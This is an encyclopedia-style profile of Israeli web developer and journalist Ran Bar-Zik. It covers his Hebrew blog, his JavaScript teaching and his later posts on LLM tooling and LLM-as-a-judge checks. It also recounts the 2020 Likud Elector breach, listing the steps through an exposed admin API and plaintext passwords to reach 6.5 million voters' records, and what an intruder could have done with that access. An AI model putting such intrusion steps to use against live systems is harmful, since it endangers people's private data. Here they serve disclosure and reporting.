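# Ran Bar-Zik: Israeli web developer, Hebrew technology blogger and Haaretz columnist

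## A self-taught developer's blog and programming books in Hebrew

Ran Bar-Zik is an Israeli software developer who writes about technology in Hebrew. He has run Internet Israel, a blog on web development, since 2008 and has written several programming books. *Ono Lecturer Sings Praises of Israeli Whiskey and Explains "Data Brokerage"*, an Ono Academic College notice about a radio interview, describes him as a computer science lecturer, a technology columnist for the newspaper Haaretz and a "white-hat" hacker, someone who exposes security holes to protect the public.

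In Internet Israel's *על ג'אווהסקריפט* ("About JavaScript"), a sample chapter from his book on the language, Bar-Zik writes that he never studied computer science at a university or college and had no programming teacher until a very late age. He began learning to program in 1996, when the internet had nothing on the subject in Hebrew and very little in English. The English material was mostly technical documentation, which is more useful to people who already know a programming language than to people trying to learn it.

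Conference programmes document a few points in his later career. In *רן בר-זיק*, Miriam Schwab introduced him to the 2014 audience of WordCamp Israel, a conference on the WordPress publishing system, as an experienced PHP programmer who also knew Drupal and Joomla. PHP is a language that runs on web servers, and WordPress, Drupal and Joomla are content management systems, ready-made PHP software for running websites. WordPress.tv's *Speakers* (2016) summarises the more specialised talk he gave at the conference two years later on continuous integration, the practice of merging new code often and using scripts for delivery work that people used to do by hand.

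By 2023 Bar-Zik had changed jobs and was a senior software architect at CyberArk, an Israeli information-security company, according to PyData's *Ran Bar Zik* (2023), a speaker page for a data conference in Tel Aviv. The page also lists him as a journalist at TheMarker, the business newspaper of the Haaretz group, and as a lecturer at Haifa university. Ono Academic College's *Ono Computer Expert Discusses Closing the Internet During Protests* (2022) describes him as a lecturer at Ono in December 2022, so he either changed institutions within the year or taught at both. His 2023 talk was about the risks of anonymised data. People may still be identifiable in records that an organisation shares after removing names and other direct identifiers.

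### Internet Israel

Bar-Zik says he has run the blog since 2008 and updates it every week. It mainly covers web development, especially the front end, the part of a website or application that runs in the user's browser.

Front-end developers mainly use three languages. HTML marks up the content of a page so that the browser can distinguish a heading from a paragraph or a link. CSS controls colours, fonts and layout. JavaScript, the programming language of the three, lets a developer make a button do something, check a form before the user sends it, or change one part of a page without changing the rest. The blog has also always covered a good deal of the back end, which consists of the code and databases on the server.

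In January 2009, when the site was at most a year old, Bar-Zik was teaching jQuery, a collection of reusable code that made common JavaScript tasks much shorter to write. After an introductory article, he broke one small function into a selector, which picks out elements on the page, an action, and the function that runs. He reused that example in later articles to explain selectors more fully. Alongside the series, he published shorter practical pieces. In one, he warned that hiding text with the CSS setting `display: none`, then a common trick, could get a site removed from a search engine. In another, he openly attacked Dreamweaver and FrontPage, programs that generate web pages for people who would rather not write the code, and argued that nobody should ever build a site with one.

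At that stage he also wrote for people who were not programmers. The same month's posts include advice to business owners on choosing a professional to build their site, and news about telephone companies entering the home internet market. The recent list of articles includes little of this, and most entries are written for readers who already write code or want to start.

The posts span enough years to also show how quickly this sort of knowledge goes out of date. In January 2009 Bar-Zik recommended Flash, a browser add-on, as the best and most accessible way to put video on a page. The following year, his *HTML5* explained how to do it with the video element in the new version of HTML, with Flash only as a fallback for Internet Explorer versions 6 to 8. Rounded corners needed an article of tips and workarounds in 2009, alongside Bar-Zik's *עורך ווקטורי חינמי ברשת* ("A free vector editor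 on the web"), but by 2010 he could show readers how to create them, and colour gradients, with CSS alone.

Bar-Zik spent much of the rest of 2010 on PHP. He published small modules for Drupal 6 and 7, including one that sends an email whenever a user publishes something and another that adds a Facebook "like" button. He also wrote a series on Zend Framework, a toolkit for building PHP applications. The series progressed from a "hello world" program to one that searches Twitter. That year he also posted a video of his talk on HTML5 and Internet Explorer 9 at an event Microsoft hosted for the Israeli branch of W3C, the organisation behind many web standards.

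Four years later, his server-side lessons had moved to JavaScript. In 2014 he wrote at length about Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside the browser: how to install modules with its package manager, npm, listen for events, read and write data in streams, and put a finished application on Heroku, a hosting service. A parallel series covered MongoDB, a database that stores its records as documents instead of rows in a table. He spent two articles on the choice between storing related information inside a document and referring to another document, either manually or with a built-in feature called DBRef. The same year, he lectured on Drupal security at the DrupalCamp conference. In *האם חזון אחרית הימים הגיע?* ("Has the end-of-days prophecy arrived?"), Bar-Zik asks whether developers can finally celebrate the death of Internet Explorer, and answers that they can't and that it has only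 got worse.

By 2017, Bar-Zik's blog published investigations of badly secured Israeli websites alongside posts about programming tools. *hopscotch ליצירת סיור באתר שלכם* ("hopscotch for creating a tour of your site") introduces a small JavaScript component for guiding visitors around a website, and other posts from that year recommend programs that check code for mistakes before it runs.

In 2023 Bar-Zik turned to hardware. *בניית רשת אלחוטית עם ESP32 ופייתון* ("Building a wireless network with ESP32 and Python") shows how to turn a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer on a chip, into a wireless access point with a few lines of Python. Another post shows how to make a working hacking tool from a Pi Pico, a similar device. He also writes about programming fundamentals, such as why a Python or JavaScript programmer should care about binary numbers, and about the workplace, including his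 own method for interviewing senior programmers.

The later entries are just as mixed. Bar-Zik explains how to build a remote security camera for 20 shekels, how to keep frequently used data in memory so that a program doesn't have to query the database each time, and how to make backups, which he calls the most boring subject in the world. Tutorials on AI now make up a large share of the list. He repeatedly writes about accessibility, or making sites usable for people with disabilities, and can be as blunt about it as he was about Dreamweaver. His *שימו לב* ("Take note") demonstrates that the add-ons sold as a quick fix do not bring a site up to the accessibility standard.

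Bar-Zik's tutorial on JavaScript classes, *ECMAScript 6*, is a fair example of how he teaches. He apologizes for the pun in its title (roughly, "classes with class") and then goes straight to code. A class is a template from which a program makes objects of one kind. JavaScript originally had no classes. Its objects inherit from other objects, called prototypes, and programmers who wanted classes had to imitate them. Bar-Zik first writes a class named `Book` the old way, partly inside a function and partly attached to the prototype, and calls the result a mess. He then rewrites it with the `class` keyword, which the 2015 edition of the language introduced.

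The new version is shorter and needs hardly any explanation, which is his point. He then adds one feature at a time. `HorrorBook` inherits everything from `Book` and adds a method called `scream`. The keyword `super` lets it call its parent's methods. A static method can be called without first creating a book. Most of the examples are also on CodePen, where readers can run and change the code in the browser. He closes by saying that the old syntax could already do all of this and the new one is simply easier to read.

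The code is a little hasty in places. In the old-style `Book` he declares a private variable, but his methods set a public property of the same name, so nothing uses the private one. The `scream` method replaces itself with the value `true` the first time it runs, so a second call on the same book would fail. Neither slip undermines the comparison between old and new syntax, but a beginner who experiments with the example, as Bar-Zik generally urges beginners to do, could quickly run into the second.

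### The JavaScript book

According to PyData, Bar-Zik had written six books on software development by 2023. His ideas about learning are clearest in the JavaScript book, because he explains them in the sample chapter before teaching any code.

Bar-Zik's JavaScript book began with a relative who wanted to learn the language from scratch and could not find a book in Hebrew. He writes that the existing Hebrew material was thin and old. Some school booklets still taught standards that had gone out of use in 2007, and nothing in Hebrew dealt properly with the newest ones, from 2017. Bar-Zik started writing explanations for his relative, then decided to expand them into a book. It is meant for beginners and for working programmers who want to strengthen their knowledge.

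The short history of JavaScript at the start of the chapter helps explain why a ten-year-old booklet matters so much. Bar-Zik dates the language's beginnings to 1993, but Brendan Eich created it in 1995 at Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time. The rest of the history is accurate. Netscape chose the name to borrow some of the popularity of Java, an unrelated language. In 1996 the company handed control of the standard to Ecma, a European standards body, which published the first edition in 1997 under the name ECMAScript. Bar-Zik compares ECMAScript to an outline plan and JavaScript to what browser makers build from it.

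Microsoft kept using its own version, JScript, until the two camps met in Oslo in 2008. He jokes that these talks succeeded, unlike certain other peace talks in Oslo. They led to ES5, an edition that every browser of the day adopted. Google's Chrome came with V8, a very fast JavaScript engine, and libraries such as jQuery, and later React, Angular and Vue, made it practical to build complex applications in the browser. Node.js made it possible to run the language on servers.

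A pupil with one of the old booklets would have missed nearly all of this. The 2007 date is hard to explain, since no edition of ECMAScript lapsed that year. The 1999 edition stayed current until ES5 replaced it in 2009. Bar-Zik may have had older browser-specific techniques in mind, but his broader complaint doesn't depend on the date. The standard now changes every year, and he warns readers that even a current book will describe features some browsers don't support yet, because browser makers take time to adopt each change.

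Bar-Zik taught himself to program, but he says he is not really proud of it. He considers learning alone and without guidance inefficient, and he wants to spare readers the experience of working a language out from its formal documentation. Guidance, for him, can come from a lecturer, a website with a full explanation, a forum where experienced people answer questions or point to better material, or simply a place to practise. The book is meant to provide this kind of guidance. His evidence is his own experience, and he did become a senior software architect by the method he calls inefficient. But his claim is about the effort involved, and his years of learning without a teacher give him a reasonable basis for judging that.

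The rules he drew from those years are concrete:

- Set up an orderly folder for the work, and deal with anything on the computer that keeps interrupting, such as update notices.
- Take the chapters in order. Ajax, the technique by which a page exchanges data with a server in the background, makes no sense to someone who has not yet understood asynchronous code, and asynchronous code makes no sense before callbacks (functions that a program hands over to run later).
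- Read every chapter twice. The first reading is for the theory. On the second, write out or copy every example into the working folder, change the values, provoke errors and try to write something similar.
- Do the exercises at the end of the chapter, struggle with them for a while before looking at the answer, and read the answer even after solving one, since most problems have more than one solution.
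- Ask questions in the Hebrew-language groups, answer other people's, and go to workshops and meetups.

Most of this reflects a belief that people learn to code by practising as well as by studying. Bar-Zik writes that knowledge fades if a learner never uses it, just as a spoken language does. He adds to the rule about groups that most members have jobs and may not answer at once.

Bar-Zik calls two different chapters the most important in the book. In the introduction, it is the chapter of advice on how to learn. About a page later, it is the chapter on setting up a working environment, meaning the editor, files and browser a learner needs to type code and see it run. He considers this setup the hardest part of starting any new language, so the first lesson contains hardly any programming.

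The lesson needs two text files in one folder. The first, `index.html`, is an almost empty web page. Its only working part is a line that instructs the browser to fetch and run the second file:

```
<script src="./source.js"></script>
```

The second file, `source.js`, holds the JavaScript. At first it contains a single command, `document.write`, which puts "Hello World!" on the page. The learner saves both files and opens `index.html` in Chrome or Firefox. If the greeting appears, the files are linked correctly and the environment works.

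Next comes the console, a panel among the browser's developer tools where programmers see messages and errors that ordinary visitors never notice. The learner opens it with Ctrl+Shift+I on Windows and replaces the contents of `source.js` with this:

```
console.log('Hello World!');
```

The browser does not update the page automatically when the file changes, so the learner has to reload it. The page is then blank, and the greeting appears in the console. Bar-Zik wants readers to use the console from here on because it is far more convenient for displaying results. When a program fails, the browser also prints the error there in red and shows which line caused it.

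He sets the first exercise only after this. The learner makes the console print "Ahla Bahla", Israeli slang for "great", instead of "Hello World" by changing the text between the quotation marks, saving and reloading. In the second exercise, the learner creates a new script, `targil.js` (*targil* is Hebrew for "exercise"), which prints "I am new file". This tests whether the learner understands how the two files are connected, because the new script won't run until the line in `index.html` points to it.

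Experienced programmers would finish all of this in a couple of minutes, but Bar-Zik gives nearly as much space to what can go wrong. He calls the first run the step most prone to disaster. Windows may hide file extensions, so that a file shown as `index.html` is really `index.html.txt`. A privacy add-on in the browser may block the script. A quotation mark may be missing, which is one reason he recommends Visual Studio Code, a free editor that flags such errors as the user types, although Notepad would do in principle. Some readers evidently still got stuck. The blog's list of JavaScript articles, which begins with Bar-Zik's *שימוש ב-SLM מסוג ג׳מיני נאנו על דפדפן כרום* ("Using the Gemini Nano small language model in Chrome"), includes a post of videos and other aids for people who have built their practice environment and cannot get it to work.

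## The exposed voter register of 2020 and the work for Haaretz

Bar-Zik was publishing security investigations on Internet Israel years before one of them drew coverage abroad. In 2017 he wrote that "another" political party was exposing its voter database to outsiders, evidently not the first such case he knew of, and that nobody really cared. The same year he described how serious security failures let anyone read the details of tens of thousands of citizens online. He also explained how faults in the website of Rami Levy Communications, a phone company, let a stranger get a customer's call records using only the customer's number.

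Bar-Zik also wrote about subjects other than leaked data. He told readers that the "live" map of cyber threats on the website of Bezeq, a large telecoms company, wasn't live. When the Jerusalem Post's website severely slowed visitors' computers, he explained that a script on the site was using them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing the calculations that earn new coins. He also wrote a guide to building a brute-force tool, which tries one password after another until one works.

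In February 2020, Bar-Zik tested a fault in a campaign application called Elector that was even easier to exploit than the Rami Levy fault, which had been fairly easy.

### What Likud put into Elector

On 2 March 2020, Israel held its third election in under a year. Before each election, the Central Elections Committee gives the parties the voter register, the official list of everyone entitled to vote. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the parties must keep it secure, not give it to anyone else and erase it after the vote.

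Likud, the party of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, was running its campaign with the app Elector. Many English-language reports call the company behind it Feed-b, and others call it Elector Software. Omer Kabir (2020) explains how the app worked in *An Election App Breach Exposed the Personal Data of 6.5 Million Israelis*, an article for the business newspaper Calcalist. A volunteer logged in and entered the names of friends, relatives and neighbours who supported the party. The app looked for each name among the voters. If several people shared it, the volunteer picked the right one, and the app then connected that supporter to an identity number.

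On election day, party representatives at polling stations could enter who had voted. Headquarters could then see which supporters had not voted and have call centres phone them or send them WhatsApp messages. Likud uploaded the whole register because this matching requires a full list of voters to search.

The party was also collecting its own information. By 7 February the system held extended details on more than 20,000 supporters and 15,000 potential supporters, up from zero on 28 January. Some of these people had never signed up, because users could add phone numbers and other details of friends and relatives they thought might vote Likud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Likud Election App Exposes All Israel's Voters* identifies this practice as a possible breach of privacy law in itself.

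Netanyahu promoted the app at a rally in Ramla the week before the story broke, urging the crowd to take out their phones and register. Privacy campaigners were already worried. Elector's chief executive, Tzur Yamin, told Calcalist that security mattered to him personally. He said he founded the company partly because earlier systems let anyone who volunteered at a party's headquarters for a few days see the entire register.

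### From the page source to the register

On Friday 7 February an anonymous message in English reached the tip inbox of CyberCyber, an Israeli security podcast that the activist hacker Noam Rotem hosts with Ido Kenan. The sender included instructions and a proof of concept, a demonstration that the method worked. Bar Zik (2020), in *Security breach leaks the personal data of all 6.5 million Israeli voters*, the English version of his Hebrew post, sets out what he did next:

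1. He opened Elector's website in a browser and chose "View page source", which displays the code a site sends to every visitor.
2. At the very beginning of that code he found a link to `/get-admin-users`. This was part of the site's API, the set of addresses through which programs request data from a server.
3. He opened the address. The server returned a list of administrators' account details, with the passwords in readable text.
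4. He logged in with those details and could see the voters' data, along with a list of managers and their passwords.

He was looking at the register within a minute. Kabir adds that the account he used had the name "the Likud for the Knesset".

The page source contained only the link, not the passwords, as Kovacs reports in *Israel's Likud Party Exposed Details of Over 6 Million Voters* for the trade publication SecurityWeek. Page source is always public, but the link would have been harmless if Elector's server had checked who was asking before it returned anything. Elector's developers had also left the passwords readable, when the normal practice is to store only a scrambled version that nobody can simply copy and use.

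Even then, two-factor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to the administrator's phone, could have stopped Bar-Zik at the login page, but Elector didn't have it. Kovacs reports that Bar-Zik also found no logging and no mechanism for detecting suspicious activity. He was able to connect from an address outside Israel without being blocked.

*Israeli voter data leaked* (The Hacker News, 2020) reports that Bar-Zik blamed the leak on the company's negligence rather than on a vulnerability in the app. An API that gives passwords to anyone who requests them is a vulnerability by most definitions, but he presumably meant that an intruder needed no technical skill.

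The database held the full names, identity numbers, addresses and gender of 6,453,254 voters, and for some of them phone numbers and parents' names. It was current enough to include the new address Bar-Zik had registered only three weeks earlier.

According to Kabir, an intruder could have done more than copy the register. Likud had bought 750,000 text messages in advance and had sent 300,000, so an intruder could have sent the other 450,000 in the party's name. An intruder could also have sent a notification to every volunteer who had installed the app, for example telling them to install an "update" that was really spyware. Bar-Zik did neither, and writes that he was bound by Israel's computer law of 1995, stayed on the site only long enough to understand the damage, then logged out and reported it at once.

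### Who found the breach

News organisations disagreed about whom to credit. JTA names only Bar-Zik, then a developer at Verizon Media, while Calcalist names both him and Rotem. An Associated Press story, published by Ynetnews as *Likud app leaks millions of voters' data*, says Rotem was the first to reveal the breach, on the podcast, after independently confirming an anonymous tip. Security Affairs says Bar-Zik discovered the data during a security audit, which doesn't match his own account of the tip.

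These accounts are mostly consistent. The anonymous sender found the security flaw. Bar-Zik investigated it with Rotem's help, and on the same Friday they reported it to the National Cyber Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. Rotem then discussed it on CyberCyber, and Bar-Zik published the technical steps on his blog. It is less clear who went public first. JTA credits the technology site ZDNet with the first report, on Monday 10 February, but Calcalist had reported the breach on Sunday.

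So Bar-Zik deserves credit for verifying and documenting the breach, and probably for much of the public's understanding of it, but not for discovering it. Whoever sent him the tip had found the way in before he did, so he could not have been the only outsider who knew.

### Replies, investigation and ruling

Feed-b called the leak a "one-off incident that was immediately dealt with". Other accounts cast doubt on both claims. Rotem told Calcalist that the system was still online and the data still accessible on Sunday, two days after the report. By 23 February, Kabir (2020), in *Third Time's a Charm*, had counted two leaks of the register through Elector within two weeks.

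Another leak that month, unrelated to Elector, came from Likud's own website. Anyone could add a voter's identity number to a web address on the party's servers and see that person's details, so a simple program that tried possible numbers could have collected the whole register. CyberCyber had received another anonymous tip about the leak. Likud fixed the fault after Calcalist contacted it, and said that criminals were systematically targeting its sites.

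The party had given a similar answer about Elector. It said there had been an attempt to sabotage its efforts to enlist voters, and stressed that the supplier was an outside company that worked for many parties. Bar-Zik disagreed, telling Calcalist that an organisation is entirely responsible for making sure an outside supplier is trustworthy, and that any proper check would have caught failures like these.

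Bar-Zik wrote that the authorities replied promptly, but either he or Rotem complained to Calcalist about the National Cyber Directorate. The complaint was that the directorate had apparently just forwarded the report to the company and accepted its word that the hole was closed, without testing it or finding out who had taken the data. Calcalist attributed the remark to Rotem on 10 February and, in identical words, to Bar-Zik the next day. It was probably Rotem's, since it appears in the first article among several of his other comments.

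Kabir's *Following Likud App Breach, Regulator Descends on Offices of Suspected Developer* (2020) reports that on the Monday evening the Privacy Protection Authority, a unit of the Justice Ministry, announced that it had sent inspectors to a company it suspected of being the source. The authority warned the parties that they were responsible for voters' privacy even when they used outside suppliers, and could face civil or criminal charges. Kabir considered this response inadequate and late. When Calcalist had raised concerns about election apps a week earlier, the authority had only updated its guidelines and invited party representatives to conferences.

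Two lawyers, Shachar Ben Meir and Yitzhak Aviram, petitioned the Central Elections Committee, which had given the parties the register. Bar-Zik described Ben Meir's aim as cancelling the election. The committee's chairman, Supreme Court Justice Neal Hendel, decided a narrower motion, which asked for an order to stop Likud from using Elector. He held that the committee had no legal power to enforce privacy law against parties, according to *The Israeli Central Elections Committee Cannot Enforce Privacy Laws Against Political Parties* (Shoval, 2020).

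After about a year, the authority determined in early 2021 that Likud, Elector Software and Yisrael Beiteinu, another party that used the app, had all broken privacy law. According to GDPR Report's *Political parties violated Israel's privacy protection law* (2021), the leaked details the authority listed went beyond the register and included whether people supported a party and the medical condition of some who wanted transport to a polling station. Elector said that Likud had added the medical data to its own lists.

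The authority agreed with what Bar-Zik had said about suppliers in the first days. It found that the two parties had not examined the security risks, spelled out the company's security obligations or supervised the company properly.

The Times of Israel's *Justice Ministry expected to fine Likud for massive data breach* cites a Haaretz report in which ministry sources expected fines for Likud and the developer, probably of no more than several tens of thousands of shekels. Even 90,000 shekels would be less than two agorot (hundredths of a shekel) for each voter in the database. A fine on Likud would still have been the first on an Israeli party for leaking voters' data, and the authority's acting director regarded the decision as major progress.

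The Jerusalem Post's *The sky fell in on our privacy and nobody noticed* is much more scathing. It compares the expected fines unfavourably with a parking ticket, and mostly blames the law and the politicians who did not want to tighten it. Likud issued no official response. Bar-Zik's 2017 remark that a party was exposing its voters and nobody really cared would have fitted the reaction quite well.

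Nobody established publicly how many people had copied the register before Elector fixed the flaw. Rotem told the Associated Press it was very likely that others had access. Without logs of who visited, this would have been hard to check.

### Reporting for Haaretz

In March 2021, on the eve of another election, someone using the name "The Israeli Autumn" published the registration details of 6,528,565 voters and personal details of 3,179,313 people. Bar-Zik covered this leak for Haaretz, according to The Record's *Data of 6.5 million Israeli citizens leaks online*, so he was writing for the newspaper by then.

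Bar-Zik was already a journalist by February 2020, when Kovacs called him a "developer and journalist". The introduction to his English article on Elector also calls him an information security journalist. Haaretz also covered the Elector story and obtained Feed-b's reply, while Bar-Zik published his own findings on his blog. In 2021, by contrast, he was reporting on data that somebody else had published and whose origin was in dispute.

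The person behind the leak named Elector as the source. Calcalist also traced the data to the 2020 breach, according to Israel Hayom's *Report hackers breach voting app expose details of millions of Israelis online* (2021). The hackers had contacted the company beforehand and threatened to publish personal information about Yamin and his family unless the app shut down. Yamin said he was the victim of extortion and denied that the data came from his company.

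Bar-Zik could not connect the new files to Elector. He had more reason than most reporters to suspect the company, and a link would have confirmed his warning that others might have got in before him. The 2021 leak covered about 75,000 more voters than the database he had seen, which gives his caution some support. It wasn't simply a copy of that file, although someone could have combined the old register with newer data. Elector was also not the only possible source, because every party receives the register before an election and Likud's own website had exposed it too.

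## What Bar-Zik writes about AI

By 2023 Bar-Zik was writing regularly on Internet Israel about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and produce text or code on request. Most of these posts are tutorials, and he tends to give his opinions on AI within them, sometimes in a remark between two code samples.

### From asking GPT to building agents

Bar-Zik's 2023 posts about AI are for programmers who had recently started using GPT, the LLM behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. He writes on Internet Israel that anyone can ask GPT a question, but a few methods and tips make it more useful for programming. After working closely with GPT for several months, he called it a powerful tool that people really should use, with drawbacks and limits they should know about. That year he also explained how to run GPT with your own private information, and recommended Warp,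 a terminal (the window where programmers type commands) with AI features.

Another 2023 post introduces Auto-GPT, which he called the hot trend in the field. It was an early AI agent, a program in which an LLM chooses and carries out a series of steps with the help of other software. A user gave it a goal, and GPT proposed one step at a time, using the result of each to propose the next. In practice, it often repeated steps without making progress.

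By September 2024 Bar-Zik was showing readers how to run AI on their own hardware. He wrote a guide to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and then put an LLM on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. He promises that the setup takes only a few minutes and works even on a weak machine. In a follow-up on Internet Israel, he uses the TinyDolphin model and adds a ChatGPT-style page that any computer on the home network can open.

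This is possible because TinyDolphin is small. It has about 1.1 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 550 megabytes, which fits in a Raspberry Pi's memory. A model this size holds far less information than the one behind ChatGPT and makes more mistakes, but users don't have to send anything they type over the internet.

Bar-Zik used a model on a Raspberry Pi and some sensors to make a talking plant. Other half-joking projects use machine learning without an LLM. In one, readers train a model to recognise a full laundry basket in a picture and send the children a message. In a three-part series, readers set up a gas sensor on an ESP32 microcontroller, use sensor readings to train a model that spots anomalies, and run the model on the microcontroller.

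He also writes about more ordinary uses of AI, such as finding the fault in a broken WordPress site. One post shows teachers and lecturers how to make slides quickly with ChatGPT and Microsoft Designer. In its summary on Internet Israel, he calls this an AI-based solution, adds "to my regret" in brackets, and then recommends it for saving working time. The bracketed complaint is not enough to make him an AI sceptic, since he evidently finds the tool useful.

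Several other posts, one with a podcast and a video, are about protecting products that contain an LLM. In 2025 he returned to agents with a full explanation for programmers and began a series on connecting LLMs to other software.

### How an LLM calls a function through MCP

An LLM on its own only produces text. If someone asks it for the newest posts on a blog, ordinary software has to fetch them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an LLM to outside services and functions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Without such a connection, people usually copy material from one tab and paste it into another, which is slow and can leave out something important, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025).

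Bar-Zik's series starts with ready-made software, then covers a server, a client and remote servers. Internet Israel's *יצירת mcp client* ("Creating an MCP client") shows how the parts fit together. The post is undated but mentions GPT-4.1, so he wrote it in April 2025 or later.

An MCP server is a program that offers functions, known as tools. Bar-Zik's server, which he calls a bit pathetic, has only one. `get_feed` fetches the latest posts from Internet Israel, five by default. The client is the program that sits between the server and the LLM. A question then goes through these steps:

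1. The client starts the server on the same computer and requests a list of its tools. The server returns the name `get_feed`, a short description and the input the function accepts.
2. The user asks what the latest posts on Internet Israel are.
3. The client sends the question to the LLM, along with the list of tools.
4. The LLM works out whether it needs a tool. If so, it returns an instruction to the client instead of an answer.
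5. The client runs `get_feed` through the server and sends the result to the LLM.
6. The LLM uses the result to write its answer.

The instruction in step 4 is a few lines of structured text. In one of Bar-Zik's examples it includes these:

```
"type": "function_call",
"name": "get_feed",
"arguments": "{\"number\":1}"
```

This requests a single post. The LLM never runs the function, and Bar-Zik stresses that whoever calls the LLM is responsible for running the function and supplying the result. A programmer could make the client refuse some requests or ask the user first, though Bar-Zik's short example does neither.

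Most guides, including his own earlier ones, use a ready-made client. Bar-Zik considers ready-made clients excellent for ordinary users and for "vibe" programmers, who describe what they want and let an LLM write the code. Someone who wants an LLM to scan a database and act on what it finds needs a custom client. He expects most custom clients to take their input from other software and never interact with a user.

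Bar-Zik's main argument for MCP is that it saves work, since LLMs could already call tools before it existed. Programmers used to write each connection by hand, in a format that varied from one LLM to another, and a new version could break it. With MCP, a company writes one server for its service and any client can use it, a kind of standardisation Bar-Zik calls real peace of mind. Connecting ten services to three LLMs could take thirty pieces of code without MCP, but only ten servers and three clients with it.

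He slightly overstates the work saved when he says that he no longer has to write such connections. His own client still contains code that converts the server's list of tools into OpenAI's format, and anyone who switched to another company's LLM might have to rewrite it. Even OpenAI has more than one format. The client puts each tool's details inside an object called `function`, while a shorter example in the same post does not. His argument still holds, though, because the server can stay as it is, which avoids most of the work for a company with many services and few clients.

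The client is only a teaching example, and Bar-Zik is rude about it too. It allows only one round of tool use, because it leaves out the list of tools when it sends the results back to the LLM. After reading the posts, the LLM can't fetch anything else. A full agent would need to be able to call tools and read the results repeatedly.

More surprisingly, given that Bar-Zik writes about security, the client copies all its environment variables to the server, including the user's secret OpenAI key. This is harmless with his own server, but a reader who connects someone else's should pass on only the variables that server needs.

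### One LLM checks another

Internet Israel's *LLM as a judge ככלי לבדיקת מהימנות של תוצאות* ("LLM as a judge as a tool for checking the reliability of results") begins with a small display about what is happening in France. Bar-Zik prefers to have one model check the weather, another summarise the headlines and a third make a picture from the results, rather than sending one broad question to a large, expensive LLM. He uses "agents" loosely here, since the programmer has already chosen the steps.

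He expects a much better result this way, but a long chain can also fail in more places. A model may hallucinate, producing something false as if it were fact, and the models after it then build on the error. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps in a ten-step chain are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

LLM as a judge means using one LLM to check the output of another. Bar-Zik demonstrates it with two Amazon models, Nova Pro and the much cheaper Nova Lite:

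1. The program gives Nova Pro a price list: an apple costs $1, an orange $0.80 and a banana $0.50.
2. A user who has forgotten the name of "the yellow fruit" asks what it costs. Nova Pro replies that it is probably the banana, at $0.50.
3. The program sends the question and the answer to Nova Lite, with an instruction to check whether the answer is only about prices and products. Nova Lite must return a score from 0 to 100 and a justification.
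4. Nova Lite gives the answer 90.

The example only prints the score. Bar-Zik suggests that in a real product, a low score could make the program record an error and notify the user, run the chain again, or start a different check.

He then asks the same system whether Israel's prime minister is old. Nova Pro replies that this has nothing to do with fruit prices, but still gives Benjamin Netanyahu's date of birth. Nova Lite gives this answer a score of 0. Bar-Zik notes that the question and answer are legitimate but irrelevant to a service about fruit prices. A filter for malicious content would have no reason to stop them.

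Both scores are reasonable, but the justifications are worse. Nova Lite marks down the second answer partly because the prime minister's age "is not the focus of the user's prompt", though that was all the user asked about. It marks down the first for leaving out other yellow fruits, though its instructions were only to check the subject. A program that used only the scores would do the right thing in both cases, but a programmer who read the justifications to find out what had gone wrong could waste time.

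The bigger problem is that Nova Lite, the judge, never receives the price list. If Nova Pro had priced the banana at $5, the answer would still have been about prices and products, and Nova Lite would have had nothing to check the price against. So the example can catch an off-topic answer, but not the kind of hallucination that Bar-Zik warns about at the start. Adding the list to the judge's instructions and asking it to compare the prices would largely fix this.

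Many real questions have no such list. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?* (2025) recommends clear criteria and a set of examples labelled by people, and warns that LLMs may train on any such set that is public. The prompt's wording also matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton found that an AI grader scored everything generously when the prompt simply told it to assess quality. Bar-Zik's narrow question about prices and products is a better start, but he tries it on only two answers.

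Bar-Zik gives one figure for how well the method works. He writes that Niv Rabin, a colleague at CyberArk, improved the filtering of malicious or problematic content by 30%, and he offers this as evidence for combining a judge with other safeguards. The figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate. If the filter had caught 60% of such content before, catching 30% more would bring the rate to 78%, while missing 30% less would bring it to 72%. Bar-Zik also does not say how much harmless content the system blocked by mistake.

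### The programmer's job

Bar-Zik has written a post on how AI is changing the programmer's role and how this change relates to earlier revolutions. Its place among the blog's other entries suggests that it dates from between 2023 and September 2024. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* makes the same comparison. It describes how programmers first connected physical circuits for each calculation, then entered binary code by flipping switches, and later used assembly language and then compiled languages such as Fortran. Each change ended one way of programming, and the article rejects the idea that AI will soon put developers out of work.

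An obvious objection is that LLMs are less reliable than compilers, which translate languages such as Fortran into machine instructions. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, but an LLM can return different code each time it gets the same request, and some of that code will be wrong.

In the MCP client post, Bar-Zik prints the code but says he doesn't want to analyse it, because that is less interesting in today's world. He tells readers to find a good working example, give it to the LLM that writes their code and tell it to do the same. He says they should then check the result to make sure the LLM isn't "doing nonsense", and to understand whether the information gets through and where it goes.

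This is very different from the JavaScript book, in which he told beginners to copy out every example themselves. He still thinks programming knowledge matters, though. In one post he asks whether CSS is still worth learning when ChatGPT can write front-end code so quickly, and in the title he promises reasons to get to know its new features. In another he explains coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on one another, and recommends the concept especially to people who direct an LLM as it writes code. But programmers who can spot an LLM's nonsense have mostly learned to do so by writing code themselves, and a beginner who starts with his newer advice would get much less of that practice.

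The first half of the advice, letting the LLM write the code, has become normal at some companies. In *Coding is only 20% of the effort*, Keisari writes that some departments at the Israeli company Priority Software have not written a line of code by hand for more than six months. Keisari was arguing for a new way of working, so Priority may not be typical. But in *The xEngineer*, Mordo, Haim and Yonay describe a similar change at the website-building company Wix. They argue that writing code is gradually becoming a commodity and that engineers are becoming people who define problems and design systems.

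Programmers may follow the second half less closely. In the July 2026 article *The End of Determinism*, Enden, another Wix engineer, admits to having shipped code without fully understanding it or being fluent in its programming language. Enden writes that this would have been a fireable offence a year earlier.

Bar-Zik asks programmers to know at least where the information goes, even if they don't understand every line. That would have been enough to catch the fault in Elector in 2020, when the server sent administrators' passwords to anyone who opened the right address.
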